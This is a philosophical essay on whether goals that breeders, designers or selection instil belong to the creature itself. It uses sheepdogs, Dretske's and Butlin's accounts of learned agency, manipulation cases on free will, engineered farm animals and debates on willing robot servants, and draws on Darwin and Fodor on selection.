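But a guided missile also turns when its target turns. Fulda says that a missile's goals are derivative because its design determines them, whereas the goals of naturally occurring systems are intrinsic. A collie is hard to classify this way, because people partly designed it and it also maintains itself. If the missile's goal is derivative because the missile was designed, the collie's herding may be derivative too. But the herding can be the collie's own if the missile's goal is derivative because the missile has no need to keep itself going. Arto is a reason to prefer the second explanation, since its makers designed all of it and it can still do well or badly.

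DiFrisco's demand for reports is too strict for animals like dogs. The rat in Dickinson's test with the unappealing food reported nothing, but its behaviour was evidence of what it was pressing the lever for. A collie's handling of a scattered flock could be similar evidence. We have no such test for a watermelon, so it is safer to say that it has a good of its own than that it wants anything.

The self-maintenance account also leaves out some of a dog's goals. Nicholson holds that an organism ultimately serves no purpose except to maintain its own organization. But when a collie keeps chasing sheep on a cut foot, the running doesn't help its body, and if nobody is going to feed it for the work, the chase does nothing to keep it alive. The collie still changes direction whenever the sheep do, which suggests that the chase has a goal other than self-maintenance.

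## Goals that come from an individual's own learning

A collie may turn whenever the sheep turn because it inherited that response or because it learned it in earlier chases. The American philosopher Fred Dretske held that this difference determines whether the dog has a reason of its own for turning. He defended the view in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and returned to it in "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999).

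### Reasons and wiring

Dretske wanted to know how reasons can explain behavior if biology explains how bodies move. Someone walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is a beer in the fridge. But nerve signals and muscle contractions also explain his movement, and they seem to leave nothing for his beliefs and desires to explain.

Dretske answers by distinguishing triggering causes from structuring causes. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the difference with a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The triggering cause is that the heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. The structuring cause is whatever explains why the thermostat controls the garage door instead of the furnace. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or did it as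 a joke. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske uses the example of a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes.

On his view, reasons are structuring causes. Biology explains how a signal in the brain moves a leg, and an animal's reasons explain why that signal controls that movement.

For this he needs the idea of indication. One thing indicates another if it reliably goes with it, as a wide ring in a tree trunk indicates a year of strong growth. The tree does nothing with this information. An internal state becomes something like a belief only when it gains control of a movement because of what it indicates. According to Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Dretske counts something a system does as an action if it meets three conditions:

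1. Some internal state of the system correlates with a feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce this output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A rat in a laboratory box can meet all three. When a light comes on, some state in the rat's brain indicates the light, but at first this state doesn't affect whether the rat presses a lever. Pressing the lever brings food only while the light is on. After enough rewards, the state makes the rat press. If the food had not depended on the light, the state would never have come to control the pressing, so what it indicates helps to explain why the rat now presses.

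A thermostat fails the test because it learned nothing. An engineer connected its metal strip to the furnace because the strip indicates temperature. Dretske gives the example of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must track the season, but the plant didn't learn to change colour in response.

### Inherited responses

Animals also have responses that they didn't learn. Ganson's *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* gives the example of predators that avoid brightly coloured poisonous frogs. The frogs can be so deadly that a predator has no chance to learn from its mistakes, so the avoidance has to come from natural selection. If these predators end up in a place where the only bright frogs are harmless mimics, they still avoid the frogs, even though bright colours there no longer indicate poison. A learned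 response usually fades once it no longer benefits the animal. Dretske concludes that the information plays an active role in the learned response but not in the inherited one.

Ganson mentions habits as an exception, since they continue without further reward. Dretske can still count a habit as the animal's own, because what the animal's internal state indicated earlier in its life explains how the habit formed. So inherited responses fail to qualify because the relevant history belongs to the animal's ancestors, not because the responses persist.

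This test gives the same result whether nature or a breeder selected the animal's ancestors. Elliott Sober's argument that selection can't explain why an individual has its traits would give Dretske some support, because Dretske is asking why a particular animal's internal state controls its movements.

### A stalk and a whistle

Suppose a young collie sees sheep for the first time, lowers its head, stalks them and circles to the far side. Some state of its visual system responds to the moving animals and triggers the stalking. It does so because shepherds bred from earlier dogs in which a similar connection was useful. Nothing in this dog's own experience explains the connection, so by Dretske's test the dog has no reason of its own to stalk.

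Now suppose a handler teaches the same dog to lie down at a long whistle. At first the sound has no particular effect on the dog's behavior. The handler then rewards the dog for lying down after the whistle, but not at other times. The dog's internal response to the sound comes to make it lie down because that response indicates that lying down will bring a reward. If the handler began to reward standing up instead, the dog would probably learn to stand.

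The trained response therefore passes the test and the bred one fails. Most people would expect the opposite, because stalking looks like part of the dog's nature and lying down at a whistle looks like obedience. People chose both behaviors, but breeders helped to settle the connection between seeing sheep and stalking before the dog was born. The handler only arranged the consequences of lying down, and the dog formed the connection between the whistle and lying down by learning.

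The goals of real dogs won't divide so neatly into inherited and learned ones. *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* describes Daniel Lehrman's 1953 criticism of Lorenz, who had classed many animal behaviours as innate. Lehrman agreed that inexperienced animals can perform the typical behaviour of their species, but pointed out that this behaviour appears only through each individual's development and isn't already present in the genes in some hidden form.

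Bred and learned behaviour are distinct, but the line between them is blurred. A sheepdog pup could start stalking as it develops without ever learning what stalking achieves, since development includes more than learning. But after working sheep a few times, a pup may have found that circling wide bunches them and running straight at them scatters them. If it now circles partly for that reason, an inherited response has become partly learned.

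*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a reply to another of Dretske's papers, distinguishes a system's acquiring an internal state from that state's coming to represent something. Engineers could therefore build a machine with states "destined" to acquire particular meanings later. Breeders may have done something similar to collies. A pup inherits the connection between seeing sheep and stalking them, and experience with sheep then gives the pup its own reason to keep stalking.

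### Learning answers and learning consequences

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it assigned probabilities to the possible labels for each picture, and an algorithm then adjusted its internal connections to make the correct label more likely. Eventually some pattern of activity inside it correlated with pictures of pandas, and caused the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet meets all three conditions, but it performs a function, as a heart does, and doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

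In supervised learning, the feedback gives the right answer for each input, and the system's answer has no effect on which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a numerical reward after each action, and its actions affect the situations it meets later. Butlin's example is a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. A move in such a game may add nothing to the score but be the only way to reach a position where high scores are possible.

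Suppose that, in a simplified version of herding, a learner can rush straight at a flock, which earns 2 points, scatters the sheep and ends the attempt. It can instead circle behind them, which earns nothing, and then walk forward to drive them into a pen, which earns 10.

A supervised learner might train on pictures of the field, each labeled with the correct move. It would learn to answer "circle" to one picture and "walk forward" to another. But its feedback contains nothing about what circling leads to, so it can't learn to circle for the sake of the result.

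A reinforcement learner can. In the method Butlin describes, called Q-learning, it keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that each move will lead to. After each move it calculates an error:

R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

R is the reward the learner just received, Q(next) is its estimate for the best move in the new situation, and Q(now) is its estimate for the move it just made. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and each correction changes the estimate by half the error. If the learner tries circling and then walking forward three times, its estimates change as follows.

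| After attempt | Estimate for circling | Estimate for walking forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

On the first attempt, circling earns nothing and leads to a position the learner doesn't yet value, so the estimate for circling stays at 0. Walking forward then earns 10, and its estimate rises halfway, to 5. On the second attempt, circling leads to a position with an estimate of 5. The error is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so the estimate for circling rises to 2.25, already more than the 2 points rushing in can earn. The learner now favours circling because of what it leads to, although circling itself has never earned a point.

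Butlin calls behaviour of this kind instrumental. He defines an agent as a system that produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and must work to increase some kind of feedback over a whole episode, not just at the next step.

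Someone could record this learner's moves and use supervised learning to train a second system to copy them. The copy might behave identically, but Butlin denies that it is an agent. It circles only because its training examples include circling, and they include circling because it was useful to the original learner. If the copy seems to have the goal of penning sheep, that goal is a good candidate for a derived goal.

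Butlin also uses this difference to separate goals from functions. Any learning from feedback can give part of a system a function, so a pattern inside AlexNet can have the function of picking out pandas. Only learning that is sensitive to instrumental value gives the whole system a goal.

Butlin leaves testing his account on animals to later work, but the account suggests a difference between two ways of training the collie. In a simple yard drill, the handler whistles, the dog lies down and it immediately gets a biscuit. The next whistle comes whatever the dog does. Butlin holds that machines are not generally agents if they only learn which of several options brings the most reward, without affecting their later situation. A dog can learn about longer sequences, but it doesn't need to in this drill. Among sheep, lying down may stop the flock from bolting and so change what the dog can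 do next. Work in the field is therefore a clearer example of the dog pursuing a goal than the drill is.

The dog might still fail Dickinson's test with the unappealing food. Butlin says he isn't trying to capture the difference between goal-directed behaviour and habit. He also holds that a system can go on acting after it has stopped learning, because its past learning still explains what it does. An old collie that works from habit could therefore have a goal in his sense.

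### Who sets the rewards

The handler decides what earns a biscuit, so one could say the handler has programmed the dog by a slower method. Similarly, the experimenter decides that the rat's lever will work only when the light is on.

Dretske reasonably answers that the engineer connects the thermostat's strip to the furnace because the engineer knows what the strip indicates, whereas the rat's own learning makes the connection inside the rat. The experimenter needn't know which state of the rat's brain tracks the light. Wasps also affect what birds learn, by stinging them, but few people would say that a bird's caution belongs to the wasps.

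When a sheepdog learns to lie down, the response becomes its own, but the dog doesn't take on the handler's goal. The dog may lie down because it wants a biscuit, while the handler wants the sheep to settle.

A biscuit can work as a reward only because dogs inherit a liking for food. According to Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993), Dretske holds that a basic desire for something is a tendency to learn whatever behaviour brings it about. For a keen collie, the reward may be another chance to chase the sheep. In that case, breeders may have supplied the desire that makes the training work, and the dog would have learned a means to an end that people bred into it.

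Butlin points out that in all real cases the ability to learn comes from natural selection or design. If goals that depend on something inherited couldn't be an individual's own, people would have no goals of their own either. But if an inherited desire for sheep can be the dog's own, it isn't obvious why the stalk, its inherited way of pursuing them, can't be. Dretske can say that the desire shapes what the dog learns, whereas the stalk just happens when sheep appear. That supports distinguishing acting for a reason from merely responding, but it doesn't show that the response belongs to the breeder.

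### Acting on instinct

Ganson argues that Dretske is wrong to say that information explains nothing in inherited responses. Some molluscs snap shut when a shadow falls on them, which may mean a predator is near. If they moved to a place without predators, they would still close, but almost every closure would be a false alarm. The information that shadows carry about predators therefore explains why closing succeeds, though not why the shell closes on a given occasion.

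Ganson's argument is a good defense of instinct. It shows that an inherited response can depend on information about the world. But Ganson measures success by inclusive fitness, which a collie doesn't pursue when it stalks sheep, so the argument doesn't show that the animal wants anything.

Ludwig objects that Dretske makes reasons depend too much on the past. If we became convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what he did by what he wanted and believed. On Dretske's theory we couldn't, because that person would have no history of learning. Butlin accepts this consequence for an exact copy of a person that appears by chance, saying it would not immediately be an agent.

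Ludwig also argues that the theory doesn't explain how reasons affect behaviour even in animals that have learned. The dog's internal response to the whistle first has to indicate that lying down brings a reward. It counts as a belief only once it has gained control of the dog's behaviour for that reason, so being a belief can't explain how it gained control. A defender could say that calling the state a belief points to the earlier facts that explain this. Ludwig finds this implausible and asks why we wouldn't just mention those facts. His objection is a serious problem for Dretske's theory of reasons, but the dog's own past still explains why it lies down at the whistle.

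One could instead look at how an animal chooses its actions at the time. Suppose a pup that has never met sheep sets out to head off a straying ewe, finds a gate in the way and immediately takes another route to the same place. This would be some evidence that the pup had a goal, even though it had not yet learned what herding brings. Butlin objects that such accounts have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from the Atari program, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. That is a good reason to look at how those two systems learned, but it doesn't show that the pup needs a history of learning to have a goal.

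## Does a goal belong to whoever intended it?

Suppose parents want their child to become a musician, and they arrange her genes and upbringing so that she is likely to want this too. She grows up badly wanting to be a musician and takes steps to become one. Her parents' intentions help to explain why she has this goal, but she is the one who has it. If they decided they would rather she became a dentist, she would still be trying to become a musician.

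John Basl and Ronald Sandler use a child like this to argue that being made for a purpose does not rule out having goals of one's own. They mainly consider whether organisms that feel nothing, such as the bacteria that synthetic biologists design, have a good of their own, but their argument is also relevant to a collie's drive to herd.

### Two senses of "derivative"

People who call an artifact's goals derivative may mean that somebody's intention explains them. A full explanation of why a clock's parts work together to keep time has to mention the clockmaker. Basl and Sandler reply that explanations of wild organisms also have to mention other organisms. Poison ivy makes protective toxins because they discouraged animals from eating its ancestors, yet nobody concludes that protecting the plant is the animals' goal.

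The clockmaker, unlike those animals, had a result in mind. Basl and Sandler grant this, but they think it explains only how the clock came to have a goal, not which thing has the goal. The musician's parents also had a result in mind, and that didn't make the musician's goals theirs.

Basl and Sandler make the same claim about a cell with no mind. Suppose engineers have stripped its genome down to the fewest genes it needs to survive, repair itself and reproduce. If someone takes away its nutrients, the cell becomes less able to do these things, and Basl and Sandler can't see why it would be wrong to call this bad for the cell. The cell has these ends partly because its designer intended it to, but they are still the cell's ends.

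The child is a more convincing example than the cell. We can find out what she wants by watching her and asking her, without knowing anything about her parents. On Basl and Sandler's account, by contrast, a mindless organism's goals depend on why its designers or natural selection favoured its parts. So the cell's designer causes it to have goals, and the designer's choices also determine what those goals are.

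"Derivative" can also mean that people made the thing in order to use it. Basl and Sandler respond with examples of organisms bred for use. People bred some dogs to catch rats and others to work with sheep, but breaking such a dog's leg is bad for the dog as well as for its owner. Growers have bred blueberry bushes for larger crops and tastier fruit. Alkaline soil reduces the crop, but it also stunts the bushes and makes them more vulnerable to pests and disease, which Basl and Sandler count as bad for the bushes. They see no reason to judge an organism built from scratch differently, since being useful to someone explains only why it exists.

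A broken leg is bad for a dog whatever the dog wants, so the ratters and sheepdogs show that a working animal has a good of its own, but not that herding is one of its own goals. The musician is a better comparison. Shepherds help explain the collie's drive to herd, roughly as her parents help explain her ambition. If explaining a goal doesn't settle whose goal it is, the shepherds' role can't make herding theirs alone. Someone who still thinks the drive is borrowed has to point to something about the dog. Perhaps it only responds to moving animals and isn't after anything when it circles the flock. That would be a good reason to deny that it has the goal of gathering sheep, whether or not any shepherd had ever existed.

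### Thermostats and frying pans

Basl and Sandler start from the selection account of function. They hold that anything whose parts were selected to serve ends has a good of its own, and that whatever helps it reach those ends is good for it. This lets them include things without minds, such as flowers. The drawback is that they must also include thermostats, and even wheelbarrows, since someone chose a wheelbarrow's handles for a purpose.

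They accept this result. They suggest that even if people had died out, sitting in water would still be bad for a cast-iron pan and catching fire would still be bad for a computer. They add that a thing can have a good of its own without having any moral claim on us, so we may owe nothing to a pan.

Rust makes a pan worse for frying, but it is less clear that rust is bad for the pan, especially if no one is left to use it. Bombs, which Basl and Sandler include in their list of artifacts, are an even stranger case. A bomb's parts are there to make it explode, so on this account exploding would seem to be good for the bomb.

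They look for a way to exclude artifacts and reject each one they find:

- **Deny that selection creates purposes.** They think this would leave nobody able to explain why acid rain is bad for a maple tree, which has no preferences about its leaves.
- **Say that only living things have a good.** This is arbitrary, in their view, unless someone names a feature of life that makes the difference.
- **Require a system that responds to changes and repairs itself.** Computers speed up their fans when they get hot and quarantine infected files. Organisms might also have evolved without self-repair. Metabolism would still separate them from computers, but Basl and Sandler suspect that requiring metabolism is just another way of requiring life.
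- **Require a natural origin.** They think the stripped-down cell can do well or badly even though engineers made it.

They reject self-repair too quickly. A computer didn't make its own fan and remains a computer when switched off, whereas a cell has to keep rebuilding itself. Anyone who ties interests to self-maintenance, as Sune Holm does but Basl does not, therefore has a reason to treat metabolism as special.

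Basl and Sandler say the musician's goal is hers because she wants it. One can accept that claim without settling this dispute or taking a view about pans.

### Ernie and Professor Plum

Philosophers who write about free will have their own stories about people with designed goals, in which the design seems to matter a great deal. In one by Alfred Mele, a goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, meaning the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. She works out that a particular zygote, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into a man whose action will bring about the event. She makes the zygote, and thirty years later the man, Ernie, does what she planned.

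De Marco and Cyr note in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that many people think Ernie isn't responsible for his action. But if he isn't, it is hard to see how anyone else in a deterministic universe could be, since past events also settled what they would do, even if no goddess planned it. The conclusion of Mele's zygote argument is that nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything. The argument is aimed at compatibilists, who think that responsibility and determinism can coexist.

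Derk Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion through four stories about a Professor Plum, who kills a person called White.

| Case | Why Plum reasons so selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to deliberate |
| 2 | Other agents programmed him in advance |
| 3 | He grew up in a society that taught him to be selfish |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world, with no manipulators |

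Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, so Plum isn't responsible in the last case either. Michael McKenna starts from the last case instead. He says that an open-minded person should start out undecided about whether the ordinary Plum is responsible, and should therefore end up undecided about the manipulated Plum in the first case.

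Neither argument gives us a reason to doubt that Plum has the goal of killing White. Pereboom's argument depends on Plum having this goal. Pereboom stipulates that Plum meets the conditions compatibilists usually set for responsibility, such as responding to reasons and acting in line with his own attitudes about which desires to act on. If only the neuroscientists had the goal of killing White, a compatibilist could easily reply that Plum never acted on a goal of his own, and the case would not threaten compatibilism.

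Some manipulated people do seem to have desires that aren't really theirs. In another of Mele's stories, psychologists erase the values of a very kind woman called Sally while she sleeps and replace them with those of a man who enjoys killing. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, which surprises her, and she does it. It seems partly right to say that this desire wasn't Sally's own.

But De Marco and Cyr also describe Natalie, who was just as kind as Sally until an electromagnetic storm over her house changed her in much the same way. If Sally's desire is foreign to her, so is Natalie's, and nobody intended Natalie to have it. More likely, both desires are foreign because they displaced the values these women already had. A collie pup has no earlier character that breeders wiped out to make room for herding, so it resembles Ernie more than Sally.

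Some compatibilists answer the argument by saying that Diana's plan affects Ernie's responsibility, and that this makes him different from the rest of us. John Martin Fischer disagrees. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, he replaces the goddess with an ordinary couple and argues that even if they conceive Ernie with very specific intentions about what he will do, those intentions are irrelevant to whether he is responsible thirty years later.

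According to De Marco and Cyr, Fischer has also suggested that we may hesitate to blame manipulated people because we notice that they lack autonomy, which he doesn't think responsibility requires. "Autonomy" here means governing one's own life, which is much more than a self-maintaining bacterium does. Harry Frankfurt, by contrast, holds that where a person's motives came from doesn't affect how autonomous or free their choice is.

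A creature can have a goal without meeting the conditions these philosophers are debating. Few people would hold a collie morally responsible for scattering a flock, and it can want to chase sheep without having reviewed its values.

### Blind chickens

If a designed goal can be the creature's own, we might seem free to make creatures that want, or at least don't mind, whatever suits us. The philosopher Bernard Rollin came close to accepting this for farm animals, although he severely criticized factory farming. He based his ethics on an animal's *telos*, a word he took from Aristotle for the nature of a thing. In *Ethical and Societal Issues Occasioned by Xenotransplantation*, Rollin explains that pigs raised to supply organs would be healthier than farm pigs because their keepers would protect them from germs. But he didn't think they would be better off overall, because the sterile, confined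 conditions wouldn't meet the needs that come from their nature.

People can respect a pig's nature by giving it what it needs, but they could also change that nature. According to Thompson (2020), in *Philosophical ethics and the improvement of farmed animal lives*, Rollin came to think that genes determine an animal's *telos*, or nature. He held that it is wrong to frustrate this nature, but not to change it through breeding or genetic engineering, unless the change leads to persistent suffering. In *Research ethics for animal biotechnology*, Thompson traces the view to a 1986 paper in which Rollin argued that biotechnology should leave animals no worse off than traditional breeding does. Rollin also saw nothing wrong with using biotechnology to make animals less able to feel the suffering that people inflict on them.

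*Animal Morality* describes a strain of blind chickens that appeared by accident and showed fewer signs of distress in crowded conditions. Most people find the idea of farmers breeding blind birds on purpose repellent, but Thompson (2008), in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement*, found that philosophers who tried to justify this reaction often committed fallacies or assumed what they were trying to prove.

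*No Pain, No Gain?* describes Adam Shriver's suggestion that farmers replace all factory-farmed animals, not just chickens, with animals engineered to lack certain brain enzymes. These animals would still feel injuries and react to them, but lasting pain would not distress them. The paper defends a similar replacement for most research animals.

The blind hen wants food and avoids being pecked, as other hens do, and these goals are as much her own as theirs are. So we can't explain what is wrong with breeding her by saying that her goals belong to the farmer. The complaint that she has lost her sight is stronger if an engineer altered her as an embryo, because the same bird could have grown up able to see. If breeders produced her by choosing which birds to mate, she never had any sight to lose, and other parents would probably have produced a different hen.

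*Beyond Welfare* (2004) rejects the claims that such changes always harm an animal's welfare or violate its integrity, but argues that respect for the animal's dignity is still a reason against changes that prevent it from developing abilities normal for its species. Other reasons can outweigh this one. The argument matches the common reaction to blind hens, but a critic like Rollin would ask why an animal whose own nature is different should be judged by what is normal for its species.

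*Animal Morality* argues instead that an animal can be harmed without suffering. Its example is an embryo that engineers alter so that the animal can never feel distress. Since sympathy depends on being able to feel distress, the animal can't sympathize with others either, and it has lost something valuable even though it will never miss it. This argument is persuasive for animals capable of sympathy, but it is harder to apply to a hen's eyesight, unless sight is valuable to her apart from how it affects what she feels and does.

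It is also uncertain whether the birds would be better off. Kramer and Meijboom (2021) warn that it may be impossible to know whether a proposed change improves welfare until breeders have developed and tested it and people agree on what welfare is. For example, a hen that is calmer in a crowd might be worse at finding water.

Even if the blind hens did better, the farmer's reason for breeding them would be unattractive. Thompson wrote in 2020 that hens in most production facilities still had about as much space as a sheet of typing paper. The farmer could give them more room but changes the hens instead. This seems to be much of what people dislike, and it is a criticism of the farmer that doesn't depend on whose goals the hens have.

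### Willing servants

A blind hen only tolerates her cage, but *The ethics of robot servitude* (Petersen 2007) considers a creature engineered to be as intelligent as a person and to actively want to do our chores. Petersen argues that making such a creature would be permissible. He begins with retrievers, which people have bred to enjoy fetching. Having a retriever fetch doesn't wrong it, and Petersen thinks that preventing it from fetching might. He then imagines making the dog much more intelligent without changing what it likes. He doesn't think fetching would obviously become beneath it, since people find fetching dull only because of how they are made.

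Petersen's main example is a robot that gets intense pleasure from the look and smell of clean laundry. If the robot can choose its ends for itself, he argues, then doing laundry is one of its own ends, and letting it do the laundry respects that. If it can't, he argues, we wrong it no more than we wrong a washing machine.

Petersen still thinks it would be wrong to overwrite an existing person's desires, which would rule out what happened to Sally. He also thinks that if the robot reasoned its way out of wanting to do laundry, forcing it to continue would be slavery. He expects a well-designed robot to lose that desire only rarely, since it would find laundry at least as hard to give up as people find food or sex.

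A novel by Douglas Adams contains an uncomfortable case for this position. A cow that has been given a humanlike mind comes to a restaurant table, recommends parts of its own body and looks forward to being dinner. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, think that its creators have done something terrible. They don't deny that the cow wants to be eaten, but they object that it was designed with too little self-respect, because they think it has the same moral worth as the diners and yet values its life less than their brief enjoyment of a steak.

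This objection only makes sense if the wish is the cow's own. If the restaurant were just using the cow's mouth to recite a menu, the cow would be a victim, but it wouldn't be undervaluing itself.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also imagine Robo-Jeeves, a butler that adopts every preference of its owner, Wooster. If Wooster irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves has to do the same. If Wooster died, Jeeves would have to completely reorganize its desires, whereas Wooster would keep most of his if he lost Jeeves.

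In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) calls desires like these derivative, but in a different sense from Basl and Sandler's two. A willing servant wants to vacuum because some human wants a clean room. The desire is derivative because it aims at giving the human what they want, and it would be derivative even if the servant had acquired it by accident. Bales thinks that a person whose every project depends on someone else's wishes is hardly self-governing. This particular objection doesn't apply to Petersen's laundry robot, which wants clean laundry whether or not anyone else does.

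Bales has another objection that does apply to the laundry robot. He argues that being created to serve impairs a person's autonomy, even when the creator's purpose doesn't appear in what the person wants. He thinks the problem arises when the creator treats the new person as a tool, and that an outside cause isn't enough, even one that involves someone's intentions.

Why should being made as a tool matter to someone who is happy and free to leave, but will never want to? Bales considers an account he attributes to Mele, on which an implanted desire is an illegitimate influence if the person is practically unable to shed it. But people can't shed their desires for food and warmth either. Bales answers that these are only a small part of what a person wants, while a mere servant has no other desires. That helps to explain why the servant has less control over its life, but it doesn't make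 the servant's desire someone else's, just as our hunger doesn't belong to whatever gave it to us.

Schwitzgebel and Garza's example of two space probes raises the harder question of whether an agent's history affects how fully it owns its goals. Sun Probe is created with a passionate wish to dive into the Sun and send back data. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other ways to live and eventually chooses the same mission for the same reasons. The probes could be identical except for their memories, yet Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe owns its choice more fully.

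That seems right, but both probes are trying to reach the Sun. Second Probe has had a chance to compare this goal with others and reject it, so it is more responsible for keeping it. Ownership in this sense comes in degrees and takes time to acquire. A goal can be a creature's own without it, as a small child's wish for a biscuit is. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that makers of such beings should give them time to explore other values and possibly change their minds.

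In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) sets history aside and argues that self-respect is good in itself. He says that since we ought to recognize the worth of other people, it would be odd to make an exception for ourselves. He admits that classical utilitarians will probably disagree, because a world full of delighted servants contains much pleasure and very little suffering.

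The servant's makers have one more defence, the same one that made the blind hen puzzling. The servant wouldn't have existed without its wish to serve, so creating it seems not to have made it worse off. Bales replies that an act can be wrong without making anyone worse off. If a woman leaves the table at a restaurant and her husband changes her order to something healthier, he may wrong her even if she is no worse off. The comparison is imperfect because she already existed and had chosen her own meal.

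Bales's stronger example comes from Gregory Kavka, who imagined a couple having a child just so they could sell it into slavery. The child might prefer this life to none, but the couple still act wrongly. This is a good objection to the idea that creating someone is fine whenever their life is worth living. But a human slave, unlike the willing servant, wants many things that slavery prevents, so the servant's case lacks part of what horrifies us about the child's.

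Most of this doesn't carry over to dogs. Bales says labradors are not willing servants in his sense, because they have plenty of desires that don't depend on human wishes. Even their desire to fetch often outlasts anyone's desire to have things fetched. Similarly, a collie may ignore a call to stop and keep circling the sheep. It also makes little sense to complain that a dog lacks self-respect or never considered another career.

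Still, if breeders produce collies so keen that they run on injured feet until they collapse, the dogs' desire to run doesn't excuse the breeders, who are partly to blame for that desire.

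## Do breeders get what they select for?

Someone who breeds only from the keenest collies may get dogs that run on injured feet, without ever wanting them to. Charles Darwin was interested in results like this, and he gave the first chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to domesticated plants and animals. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *In the Light of Evolution* (2009), he probably did so because readers who saw what breeders could do would more easily accept that nature could make new species.

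The distinction between methodical and unconscious selection comes from Darwin. The pigeon fanciers of his day selected methodically. His example of unconscious selection was a man who keeps pointers, gets the best dogs he can and breeds from the best of those, with no wish to alter the breed. Darwin also described two flocks of Leicester sheep that a Mr Buckley and a Mr Burgess had bred from the same original stock for more than fifty years. Nobody suspected either man of bringing in other sheep, yet the flocks had come to look like different varieties.

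"Unconscious" is a slightly misleading word for this kind of selection, because Buckley and Burgess presumably chose their rams with care. Each man wanted good sheep and used his own judgment of what made a sheep good, but neither had a plan for his flock, and the result was two different varieties. If a trait gets its purpose from the mind of whoever selects it, the differences between these flocks don't seem to have a purpose.

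### Granny's zinnias

Jerry Fodor denied that natural selection has purposes to pass on, but he thought it matters greatly whether a selector has a mind. In *Against Darwinism*, he distinguishes selecting a thing from selecting for one of its traits. His example is a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell on market day. Suppose the flowers that fetch the best prices are always the ones with elaborate roots. She selects plants with both traits, but she selects for price and may know nothing about roots. If a plant without elaborate roots sold well, she would keep it.

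Natural selection has nothing in mind. Where nearly all the small dark things in the air are flies, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small dark things will eat equally well. Fodor asks what could make it true that selection favoured one of these habits and not the other. His argument runs as follows:

1. To explain why a population has a trait, the theory of natural selection has to say which of two traits that always occur together selection was for.
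2. The answer depends on what would have happened if the two had come apart.
3. Only the intentions of a selector, or general laws about which traits win, could settle what would have happened.
4. Natural selection has no intentions. There are probably no such laws either, because whether it is better to be big or small, for example, depends on everything else about the animal and its surroundings.

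Fodor concludes that the theory of natural selection can't explain why populations have the traits they have. If he is right, shepherds could select dogs for herding, but nothing could have selected wolves for hunting. A collie's herding drive would then have a definite purpose only because shepherds had one, which would be a strong reason to call it a borrowed goal.

Elliott Sober rejects the third step in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). He says there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. He uses the example of a mindless toy that sorts marbles through round holes. If all the round marbles in the batch are red and no others are, only red marbles come out at the bottom. But the toy sorts for shape, because a marble's shape lets it through, and a round green one would have passed too.

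Fodor discusses this toy in a note and agrees that it sorts for shape, which he attributes to how the mechanism works. Sober asks why there couldn't be mechanisms in nature that do the same. When farmers spray a field, for example, some insects survive because they resist the poison, whatever other traits they share. Sober also thinks there are laws of the kind Fodor wants, as long as they include the circumstances. One is, roughly, that if parents mate at random and raising a son takes as many resources as raising a daughter, selection will favour producing equal numbers of each. Stevan Harnad makes a similar point about breeding in *On Fodor on Darwinian Evolution*. A breeder can choose one of two linked traits and ignore the other, and reproductive success can likewise depend on only one of them.

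Sober's reply seems right, and it can be extended. Suppose Granny means to keep the most fragrant zinnias, but she has a poor sense of smell and is actually swayed by colour. Over the years her flowers will become brighter, not more fragrant. Her intention determines her aim, but the population responds to her criterion, which is whatever causes her to keep a plant. The National Academy of Sciences volume describes a real example in which people who hunt and fish for trophies remove the large animals they prize most, which could leave a population of smaller animals that mature earlier.

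Fodor has another worry, about minds, that is harder to answer. Different desires can lead to the same behaviour. One pup might want to gather the sheep, while its brother just likes circling things that move. If they bring in the flock equally well, they will leave equally many descendants, so Fodor argues that selection for reproductive success can't favour one desire over the other. A shepherd who knows exactly what he wants has the same problem, because he sees both pups bring in the flock and keeps both. His intention determines what he is selecting for, but not what either pup wants.

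### Grain that stays on the stalk

When wild wheat and barley ripen, the ear breaks up and scatters its seed, but a few mutant plants hold on to their grain. If people cut ripe stalks and carry them home, they collect a larger share of the mutants' grain, because much of the rest has already fallen. If they then sow some of what they collected, the next crop contains a higher proportion of mutants, even if nobody notices the difference or wants it. The farmers wanted food and some seed for next year, but which grain they could sow depended on whether it reached the basket, and the result was a crop that keeps its grain until harvest.

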